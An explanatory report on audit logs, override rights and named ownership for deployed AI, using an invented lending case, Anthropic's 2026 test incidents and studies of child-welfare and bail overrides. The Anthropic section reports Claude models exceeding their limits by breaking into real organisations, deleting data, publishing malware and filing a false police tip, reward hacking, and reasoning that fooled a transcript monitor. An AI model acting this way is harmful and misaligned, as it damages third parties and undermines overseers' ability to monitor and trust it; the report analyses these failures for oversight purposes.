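# Governing deployed AI systems: audit logs, override rights and named responsibility for failures

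## Logs, overrides and owners: what each control is meant to do

An AI system is software that produces predictions, decisions, text or actions from inputs, usually with a trained model. Lenders use such systems to screen applicants, employers to rank candidates, and hospitals to draft notes. Regulators and researchers recommend three controls once a system is in use. An audit log is a time-stamped record of what the system received, produced and did, and of who intervened, kept so that others can reconstruct events. An override is a person's decision to reject, change or stop what the system has recommended or is doing. A named owner is a specific person who answers for what the system does and has the authority to change or stop it.

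An organisation can write all three controls into a policy without changing how anyone uses the system. The invented case below shows what they need in order to have an effect.

### A wrong rejection

Suppose a lender buys a credit-scoring model from a software company. The model estimates the probability that an applicant will default. If the estimate is below 4%, the result is green and the lender approves the loan. If it is above 7%, the result is red and the lender rejects the application. Anything in between is yellow and goes to a risk analyst. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a study by the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports from its interviews that banks use much the same traffic-light procedure, although most still run it on fixed if-then rules instead of a trained model.

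An applicant has earned €3,200 a month for nine months and then drawn €1,800 a month in parental benefit for three. She will return to her job in the summer. Eleven days before she applies, an engineer at the lender changes the income figure that goes into the model from a twelve-month average to a three-month average, in order to pick up job losses sooner. Her income, as the model receives it, is now €1,800 instead of €2,850. The estimated risk comes out at 9% instead of 3%, and she gets a rejection within a minute. A complete log of the case would contain at least these entries:

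| Date and time | Entry | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:12 | Income input changes from 12-month to 3-month average | Engineer; no approver |
| 14 March, 10:14 | Application arrives; income input €1,800; model version 3.2 | None |
| 14 March, 10:14 | Estimated risk 9%, limit 7%; automatic rejection | None |
| 14 March, 10:31 | Request for manual review fails, since analysts take only yellow cases | Branch adviser |
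| 28 April, 15:40 | Applicant complains | Complaints officer |

The branch adviser knows that parents on leave usually go back to a full salary. One adviser whom HIIG interviewed got a loan through in this situation because a caseworker told him to process it manually. At the invented lender, the adviser cannot change a red result, and the analysts, who can depart from the model, never receive one. Only the head of consumer lending could reverse the rejection, and she does not learn of it until the complaint. Because she approved the model, she must explain the decision to the applicant, the board and perhaps a regulator, and make sure that it does not happen to other parents on leave.

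### What a log needs

An investigator needs the entry for 3 March to understand the case. With only the entries for 14 March, they would find a correct calculation on an odd income figure. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) works through a similar scenario, in which a bank's mortgage assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable product. The bank then has to find out which model version and settings were live at the time and who had approved them, and in many organisations those facts are scattered across configuration files, deployment records and emails. The paper proposes recording human decisions, such as approvals and waivers of a normal check, in the same sequence as the technical events.

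The events a log should record depend on the system. For hiring systems, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes calls to outside models, along with the answer returned and the component's version. An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser or a database, needs a longer record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the tools the agent called, the parameters it passed to them and the plans it rejected. Ordinary software logs rarely include this much because engineers write them to find faults. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls for logs that can serve as evidence, with one record for every decision, all in the same format, so that an auditor can compare them and notice a gap.

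The log must also resist alteration. Ojewale and colleagues use a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, and even a small change to the text gives a different code. Each log entry *e* carries a code *h* that the software computes from the entry together with the code before it:

*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

If someone at the lender later edits the entry for 3 March, its code no longer matches, and an auditor who recomputes the chain finds the first mismatch. But a person who controls the whole file can recompute every later code, and deleting the newest entries leaves a shorter chain that still passes the check. Digital signatures, or lodging the latest code with an outside time-stamping service, make both kinds of tampering harder. The chain doesn't help with events that the software never recorded.

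Storing a log is also different from log review, in which people or software read logs in a way that can lead to action. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends sampling decision logs at a set rate, for example 10%, in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Suppose the new income figure has wrongly rejected 40 people. A random 10% sample will contain about four of them, with a roughly 1.5% chance of missing all 40. If there is only one isolated error, the sample has a 90% chance of missing it. Sampling can therefore reveal patterns, but individual applicants still need a way to complain.

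Reading the log has to lead to a decision by someone. For each concern, Ojewale and colleagues want the log to record who assessed it, what evidence they used, and what they did, such as returning to the previous version or temporarily suspending the system. They also note that an audit trail establishes the order of events, but people still have to work out what caused what.

### What an override needs

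To overrule the model, the adviser would need information, time, authority and freedom from penalty. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws a related set of conditions from philosophy and psychology. An overseer must be able to make a real difference, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own actions, and want to reduce the risk. Time pressure limits how much the overseer can know and, if there is too little time, prevents them from acting at all.

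*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether the relevant signs are available, whether the overseer notices them, and whether the overseer interprets them correctly. At the lender, the income figure of €1,800 might be missing from the adviser's screen, on a page she never opens, or in plain view but mistaken for the applicant's normal salary. Each fault needs a different repair, and adding explanations is not a dependable one. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments. Their accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation.

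Part of the difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament ruptures from scans. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors made with AI assistance to automation bias. To counter this bias, the EDPS checklist proposes training with known failures, a cap on each reviewer's workload per shift, and no other duties during review.

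A formal right to override a system may have little practical effect. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to work, such as a stop button that does nothing or a workplace that disregards what the overseer does. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had the formal right to change the category, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes for fear of scrutiny from above.

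Penalties for overriding need not be formal either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts oversight as real only if overriding does not harm a reviewer's career where the employer measures throughput. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to issue debt notices, had targets for the number of notices, and the EDPS reports that many employees processed them without proper review. Lending analysts have a further reason not to override a rejection, because they are held responsible for the loss if the borrower defaults, whereas nobody learns that a wrongly rejected applicant would have repaid.

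People who are free to override a model can still do it badly. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between applicants in twelve pairs, and their pay depended on how the person they chose had performed in an earlier task. Some got advice from a discriminatory model, which used gender and nationality, some from a fair model, which left them out, and some got no advice. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, and they overrode the advice partly to suit their own preferences. Most would have earned more by following either model throughout. An online experiment with small stakes is weak evidence about a working credit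 department, but this one is a good reason to check overrides as well as permit them.

The override rate, the share of outputs that people reject or change, does not show on its own whether they are catching the model's errors. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Analysts overrule 50, but only ten of those were wrong. The override rate is 5%, the same as the model's error rate, but the analysts have missed 40 errors and overruled 40 correct recommendations.

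### What an owner needs

Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they have power, knowledge and self-control. The head of consumer lending is a named person with the power to switch the model off, but she did not know that an input had changed, because the lender allowed an engineer to change it without telling her. The branch adviser had the knowledge but not the power. By this test, neither was fully responsible for the rejection on 14 March, though the lender could have named either in its register. The head of lending can fairly be blamed for an earlier failure, which was running a system whose changes were not reported to her.

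Naming too many people can also weaken responsibility. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk that each would leave the problem to the other. Committees that can only advise have a similar weakness. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

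An owner must also face consequences, which requires someone able to impose them. Much of the literature follows the political scientist Mark Bovens, whose definition of accountability isெ set out in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024). Under this definition, an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a court, supervisor or auditor, which can ask questions, pass judgement and attach consequences. Those consequences can easily fall on the wrong person. The EDPS checklist calls for analysing the root causes of a failure instead of searching for a scapegoat. At the invented lender, the obvious scapegoat would be the engineer, who broke no rule.

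The three controls also depend on one another. Suppose the lender gives its advisers the right to send red cases to an analyst. The applicant gets her loan, and so do a few others whose advisers bother to refer them. The remaining wrongly rejected parents get no help unless the software logs those overrides with a reason, a reviewer notices how many mention parental leave, and the owner restores the old income figure. Without the log, the owner would have to rely on people's memories of the overrides. The reviewer also needs an owner to report the pattern to.

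The controls can also interfere with each other. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after every override may stop overriding when they doubt they can justify it. A lender could ask for an equally short reason when an analyst accepts a doubtful recommendation, so that accepting it is no longer easier than overriding it.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

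Accountability, responsibility and liability overlap in ordinary use, and official definitions differ slightly. OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* ties accountability to the expectation that people can explain their decisions and will act to improve a bad outcome. It ties liability to adverse legal consequences, and responsibility to a causal link between an actor and an outcome. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* instead treats responsibility as a set of duties defined in advance. The usage here is closer to the second, with responsibility applying to a task, accountability to a result, and liability to a legal claim.

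At the lender, the engineer is responsible for testing a change before it goes live. The head of consumer lending is accountable for the system's rejections, including those that result from other people's work. The company would probably be liable if the applicant can show a breach of credit or equality law, but proving a breach may require the lender's own logs. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to adapt civil procedure to such problems of evidence, but withdrew it in February 2025.

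### Providers, deployers and management systems

The rejection involves both a provider and a deployer. The software company is the provider, meaning the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The lender is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. A bank that builds and uses its own model is both provider and deployer.

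The provider had no way of knowing about the new income figure, and the lender may not know what the provider changed between two versions of the model. In *LAAF*, a review of research on accountability for language models, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) observe that both sides keep changing a system after release, so the one an inspector examined may not be the one running a week later. The Singapore Consensus therefore divides the work on agents: developers build the means of logging, and deployers configure and protect the logs and set up alerts. Under the EU AI Act, deployers must assign competent overseers with sufficient authority. The Act's duties for creditworthiness systems now start on 2 December 2027.

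McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK for *Trust and Transparency in AI*. Ten spoke of having to take third parties' compliance on blind faith, ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and three considered the provider or product developer accountable.

A management system is meant to keep such arrangements going after the people who devised them have moved on. It consists of the policies, roles, procedures and checks by which an organisation pursues set objectives. For the lender, it might include a rule that the owner approves any change to a model input, a monthly log review, and a yearly check that both take place. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for management systems of this kind, and an outside body can certify that an organisation meets it. Chaturvedi and colleagues warn that a governance committee can meet regularly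 without any record that it has changed a deployment decision.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about the controls comes mainly in four forms. Incident reports describe cases where an AI system caused harm or did something it was not permitted to do. They can trace a failure in detail, but they seldom show how often the same arrangement worked. Experiments such as the one by Gaudeul and colleagues can isolate the effect of a single change, but they use artificial tasks. Field studies observe staff working under real pressure, where many things change at once. Surveys and interviews collect what people report about their organisations, and the results of small ones depend heavily on who takes part. McCormack and colleagues, for example, found their interviewees through their own professional networks.

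Research on how well these controls work in practice is limited. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies and rated 28 as high quality. They found that researchers had tested human oversight mostly under simulated conditions.

Comparisons between organisations need care. Suppose lenders that review their logs every month make fewer wrong rejections. The reviews may be the reason, but those lenders may also be richer, employ better engineers and turn away fewer unusual applicants, or they may have started reviewing logs because a quiet year gave staff the time. A lender that reads its logs can also look worse than its competitors because it finds errors that they never count. A lender could learn more by introducing the reviews in randomly chosen branches first and having the same outside analysts re-examine a sample of rejections from every branch.

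## Anthropic's unread test transcripts, 2026

The AI company Anthropic keeps transcripts of the tests it runs on its Claude models. Each transcript is an audit log of a single run, containing the instructions the model received, the reasoning it wrote out, and each action it took and the result. In July 2026 Anthropic searched its stored transcripts and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest intrusions happened in April. The transcripts held enough detail to reconstruct the intrusions, but nobody had acted on them for three months.

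These intrusions and the other failures that Anthropic disclosed over the following months happened in tests, training and internal work, not in products that customers were using.

### The intrusions

On 21 July OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic checked its own cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing 141,006 stored runs on 23 July, halted all cybersecurity tests that day, and had identified the three intrusions by 24 July. On 27 July they notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the outside company that had built the test environments.

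In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. The prompt also did not limit where the model could look.

In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, where it stayed online for about an hour. The software ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose infrastructure the model then entered. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had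 not noticed the activity.

The July review missed a fourth intrusion. Anthropic explained in a longer assessment on 9 September that it had wanted to disclose quickly and had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts. The agent's search left out a set of runs that also had internet access. In one of those runs, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried and failed to abort its task and then broke into outside systems. Staff found the omitted runs in August, seven months later, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that was to investigate the incidents.

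### Why the transcripts raised no alarm

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) explains why the transcripts went unread. The company had monitored some high-risk tests while they ran, but it had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had put more work into monitoring its own staff's coding agents and had overlooked tests, especially those that third parties built.

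A sample was unlikely to catch the three intrusions found in July, which spanned only six of the 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. Anthropic gave no sampling rate in its August post. A reviewer who drew one of the six would also have had to recognise a real intrusion in a test where the task was to break in.

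Sampling would have been better suited to finding the open connection. If the internet was reachable in 500 of the runs, a 1% sample would have had a 99% chance of including at least one of them. A reviewer looking for outside connections could then have had the fault repaired before a model exploited it. But someone would have had to think of looking for them beforehand, and Anthropic and Irregular both assumed the environment was sealed.

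### The arithmetic of review

Reading everything is rarely possible either. Suppose a company's AI agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A software monitor checks every action and flags nine of the 10, but it also wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, or about 1,000 a day. Reviewing all 1,009 flags at five minutes each would take about 84 hours a day, the work of more than ten people on eight-hour shifts.

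If the same people read 1,009 randomly chosen actions each day, they would cover about a thousandth of the total. On average, they would come across one harmful action about every 100 days.

A second monitor can reduce the work. Suppose it rechecks the 1,009 flags and clears 900 of the 1,000 false ones, but also clears one of the nine correct ones. People then have 108 flags to read.

| What people read | Actions per day | Hours per day | Harmful actions found |
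|---|---|---|---|
| Flags from one monitor | 1,009 | 84 | 9 a day |
| Random sample of the same size | 1,009 | 84 | 1 in about 100 days |
| Flags left after a second monitor | 108 | 9 | 8 a day |

The second monitor saves 75 hours a day but misses one more harmful action. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage one action can do. A company with only enough staff to read a tenth of the first monitor's flags will find about one harmful action a day instead of eight.

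None of these methods shows how many harmful actions the monitor misses. The example has one miss among roughly 999,000 unflagged actions, so finding it through random checks would take years. A company can learn more by giving the monitor known harmful actions and counting how many it flags. Outside testers can do the same with cases that the monitor's designers did not think of.

After finding the fourth intrusion, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%. Claude then read those. At five minutes each, people would have needed about 767,000 hours, or more than 400 working years. The search found the four known intrusions again and no others as serious.

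That result is reassuring about intrusions like those Anthropic already knew about, since the search found every known case. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds, because the first scan could only pass on what it detected as internet access, and the second relied on a Claude model to judge what other Claude models had done.

### Stopping an action before it runs

Even a perfect review the next day would have come too late for the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's software. At best, their owners would have heard about it sooner. After the July incidents, Anthropic therefore built a monitor that works during test runs. If a model tries to escape its test environment, probes it aggressively or unexpectedly obtains internet access, the monitor blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person, who decides what to do next.

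Anthropic later ran several monitors on the transcripts of the first three intrusions and found that the new blocking monitor caught this behaviour reliably. The monitor's designers already knew about the incidents, however, so the result is weaker evidence than a test on new cases would be.

An existing monitor that reads transcripts afterwards did worse, flagging only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, and the monitor treated the activity as permitted. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

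Removing the reasoning is not a general solution, though. In the research model's run, the same monitor flagged passages where the model acknowledged the harm it had done, but not the actions themselves. Without the reasoning, the monitor would probably have missed the incident. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and review anything that either version flags, but it would have more false alarms to read.

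False alarms do more harm when a monitor can end a task. The cyberattack filters in Anthropic's products flagged more than 40% of the steps in each transcript and would have blocked all three intrusions. Anthropic does not use these filters in cybersecurity tests because they flag too much. A monitor in such a test has to distinguish attacks on the permitted target from attacks on anyone else, which it can do only if the permitted target is specified. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state the limits of the exercise in every prompt and to give the monitor the same information.

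### Correct flags that people dismissed

A flag also has no effect if the person reading it mistakenly decides there is no problem. Anthropic found that this had happened in its training.

Part of a Claude model's training takes place in environments, each of which sets a task, such as repairing a program, and scores the result automatically. If the scoring is flawed, the model can learn to score well without doing the task, for example by tampering with the check. Engineers call this reward hacking. Anthropic's software reviewed the environments for such flaws, and a person had to rule on each one it flagged.

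By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to the environments in use for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for problems, and reinstated the flagged ones only after repairs. It later found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

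An experiment by the company suggests that such flaws can lead to serious misbehaviour. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments with known weaknesses. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face intrusion, a model trained to reward-hack carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. The experimental models were trained on a concentrated set of flawed environments, so the experiment cannot show how much harm came from the few that reviewers let through.

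Anthropic did not explain why its reviewers dismissed the flags. The arithmetic above suggests one possible reason. If 1,000 of 1,009 flags are false, a reviewer who dismisses every one unread is right 99% of the time. A company that measures reviewers by speed or accuracy will not notice the problem. It could detect it by mixing known cases into the queue and counting how many each reviewer catches. It could also require a second person to confirm a sample of the dismissals.

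### Activity that no search covered

Two further failures began where Anthropic had not been looking. One involved the platforms where contractors chat with Claude and rate its answers to produce training data. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on these platforms, which about 50,000 people had access to, from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious exchanges, so no reviewer received a flag. The raw transcripts still existed, but nobody had a reason to open them.

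Anthropic later had a Claude model check everything people had typed during those eleven months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from exercises in which people try to provoke bad answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

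In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models that did not consider these platforms. It corrected the report in August, raising its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that other such gaps were now more likely to exist. An organisation can only review the systems on its list, so someone has to check the list against contracts, access accounts and bills.

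The other failure came to light in October. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), one page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

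Anthropic's July review could not have found this case. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company first concentrated on cybersecurity tests, where the internet was supposed to be off. It later added tests that used the internet on purpose, but still looked for incidents as serious as the intrusions before turning to milder ones. Starting with the most dangerous cases was reasonable, but it delayed the discovery of the false tip.

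The police tip is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or bypassed a fee or an access restriction to get data. The company describes the real-world impact as minimal. But as Rijo points out, it did not say how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it searched, so readers cannot tell how common such behaviour is. Anthropic said its new tools blocked every case it described, but it has cut off live internet access in all internal tests until it confirms that the tools work reliably.

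### The delay and the question of blame

The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The dates in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) show how much of the delay was in detecting the tip and how much was in reporting it.

| Event | Date | Anthropic finds it | Anthropic notifies those affected |
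|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth intrusion | January | August | By 9 September |
| First three intrusions | April at the earliest | 24 July | From 27 July |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police. The volume of transcripts can explain much of the 72 days, but it can't explain the other nine, because staff had already found the tip by then. In July, when the incidents were more serious and there were three organisations to contact, the company began notifying people within three days. The police said their own safeguards had limited the impact, but this did not make it less serious that an AI system had posed as someone with knowledge of a homicide.

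Anthropic says it treats such failures in the spirit of a blameless postmortem, a review that looks for the conditions behind a mistake without punishing whoever made it. The usual argument is that people describe their errors more fully when they do not fear for their jobs. Anthropic's own case, a single sentence in the July report, was that many factors had contributed, so it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

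It made practical sense for Anthropic not to blame the person who misconfigured the environment, or its partner company, Irregular, because it might then have left its own reviews unchanged. Anthropic listed several measures, on its own side and Irregular's, that could have prevented the intrusions or made them less likely, including checking every internet connection before the tests and monitoring the tests while they ran.

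A company can take responsibility as a whole without making any individual answer for the repair. Neither the July report nor the August post names a person who was in charge of the tests or who must show that the new monitoring works. In a blameless review, the company can still give a named manager a deadline for the repair and the authority to keep the tests switched off until the repair is done, without blaming the engineer who made the mistake. Anthropic did something similar with its training environments during the April freeze. It asked each environment's owner to test and fix it, and required a new review before anyone could use it again.

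Anthropic's account of the cause changed. In July it called the intrusions closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had been told they were in a simulation. By September, its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points within its original run and given it clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to complete a task. It found no single cause for this in their training. It still held that the intrusions would not have happened if the environments had been sealed.

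Anthropic acknowledged that in July it had relied too much on the models' own statements about what they believed. This is a particular risk with logs from AI agents, because the written explanation next to each action is only another output of the system under investigation, even though it looks like evidence of motive. Anthropic needed experiments to test these explanations.

Anthropic attributed both this mistake and the limits of the first search to its wish to publish quickly. That is a reason to issue the first notice separately from the explanation. An affected organisation needs to know within days what happened to its systems but can wait to learn the cause.

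### Beyond the laboratory

The frequency of these intrusions is weak evidence of how ordinary products behave, because the models were instructed to attack something and ran without the filters that Anthropic ships to customers. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in normal use.

A bank or hospital with AI agents can also collect more records than its staff can read, rely on a supplier's assurance that a connection is closed, or leave a system off the list. It may also be worse placed than Anthropic, which could halt its tests within a day of its first suspicion. A hospital that depends on a system for its daily work may have no easy way to stop using it, and few organisations could afford to have a model read 9.2 million transcripts.

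Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. It did not mention the certificate in the July report or the August post. A certificate covers only the activities in its stated scope, so the intrusions alone do not show that the auditors missed anything. That would depend on whether the scope included model testing and the environments that a partner such as Irregular had built.

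## Overriding a child-welfare risk score in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, staff at a county hotline take reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, an AI system that scores the long-term risk to each child. Staff see the score before it has any effect and can reject it. For more than a year, a fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores, which gave researchers a rare chance to see whether staff would follow them.

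### Who sees the score and who can reject it

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse, such as bodily injury or sexual abuse, whatever the risk score. Staff can decide whether to investigate other reports, which mostly concern neglect. These discretionary reports made up 85% of those that Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) analysed in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*.

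The first version of the tool combined two estimates. One was the probability that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other was the probability that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. The software turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering a twentieth of cases, and displayed the highest score for any child in the report. The tool drew on county records of earlier reports, criminal cases, mental-health services and public benefits.

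Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) watched and interviewed 13 of the county's staff for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. A caseworker takes the call, looks up the family's records, recommends whether to investigate, and only then runs the risk-scoring tool. A supervisor reads the report and the score and makes the final decision. The investigator who visits the family does not see the score.

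For most scores, staff can decide whether to investigate. But if any child had a foster-care score of 18 or more, the first version of the tool displayed the label "mandatory screen-in". A supervisor could still decline to investigate, but had to document the reason. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), staff followed 61% of these flags between December 2016 and November 2018 and overrode the other 39%. Cheng and colleagues reported an override rate of only 21%, but they counted children instead of reports and used scores that the county had recalculated later.

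### What staff did with wrong scores

The fault was in the database queries that fed the model. Some of them returned zero when the true value was higher, so the model could score a family with a long history as if it had none. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff saw with the scores the model should have produced. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate, reports about families already under investigation and reports without a score. The remaining 11,802 reports, from January 2015 to December 2017, included 27,575 records of individual children.

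The researchers first checked whether staff used the tool at all. The county investigated about 45% of these reports both before and after the launch, probably because it had a fixed number of investigators, but it chose different reports to investigate. Among reports whose correct score was high enough for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

They then looked for the two kinds of mistake that automation bias can cause. An error of omission is a failure to act because the system raised no alarm. Staff seem to have avoided many of these. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but the correct score was higher, staff investigated almost 60% of reports, compared with about 30% of other reports with the same displayed scores. Among reports that should have carried the mandatory label, staff were about as likely to investigate when the displayed score was far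 too low as when it was correct.

An error of commission is an action taken because the system wrongly called for it. The evidence on these errors is weaker. Staff were more likely to reject the mandatory label when it was wrong, but they still investigated 57% of the reports that should not have had it, compared with 66% of all reports with the label. Below the highest scores, they showed no clear tendency to discount a score that was too high.

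When staff investigated a family whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, the county opened a case for services more than half the time, compared with 15% for other families in that range. Because the investigators had not seen the score, this difference suggests that the call workers had noticed real problems.

The comparison is retrospective, and some scores also differed because the county's information about a family can change after the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues expected those changes to have little effect on the scores. The study's main advantage over a laboratory experiment is that it examined trained staff making real decisions about children.

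### When overriding reduces errors

Overrides can increase the number of errors even when reviewers are more likely to reverse a wrong output than a correct one. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers reverse 60 of the errors but also 90 of the 900 correct outputs. That leaves 40 old errors and adds 90 new ones, for a total of 130. If the reviewers reverse only 27 correct outputs, the total falls to 67.

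| | No overrides | 90 correct outputs reversed | 27 correct outputs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors reversed | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Errors remaining from the system | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Errors added by reviewers | 0 | 90 | 27 |
| Total errors | 100 | 130 | 67 |
| Share of overrides that were right | None made | 40% | 69% |

If the system makes *E* errors, and reviewers reverse *W* wrong outputs and *R* right ones, the number of errors afterwards is:

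*E* − *W* + *R*

This is smaller than *E* only when *W* is larger than *R*. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, overrides help only when people reverse more wrong outputs than right ones.

The rule becomes harder to satisfy as the system improves. With 900 right outputs and 100 wrong ones, reviewers must be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a right one to satisfy it. They were six times as likely in the first case (60% against 10%) and 20 times as likely in the second (60% against 3%). If the system made only 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, reviewers would have to be more than 49 times as likely.

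Errors are seldom equally harmful in child welfare, though. If each of the 60 corrected errors was a child in danger whom the county would have missed, and each of the 90 new errors was a needless investigation, then the overrides do more good than harm when missing a child in danger is more than one and a half times as bad as investigating a family needlessly.

Applying the rule to the mandatory label makes the Allegheny result look less favourable. Staff declined to investigate 34% of all labelled reports and 43% of the wrongly labelled ones. Wrong labels would account for more than half of these overrides only if more than about 40% of all labels were wrong. The true share was probably lower, since most displayed scores were close to correct. These overrides therefore probably added more errors than they removed, measured against the correct score.

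But the correct score is a poor test of whether a particular call needs an investigation. Cheng and colleagues watched a caseworker handle a report with a score of 20, the maximum, about a child already in custody. The caseworker expected the family's long history with the county to produce a high score but saw no use in investigating a home where the child no longer lived, so that override should not be counted as an error.

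### Judges who override risk scores

Bail decisions allow a stricter test because the law gives judges a narrower aim. When judges decide whether a defendant stays in jail before trial, they may consider only the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, which is roughly what a pretrial risk score predicts.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. They compared each judge's record with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so they estimated this using the near-random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom release more people than others.

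Judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Almost 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

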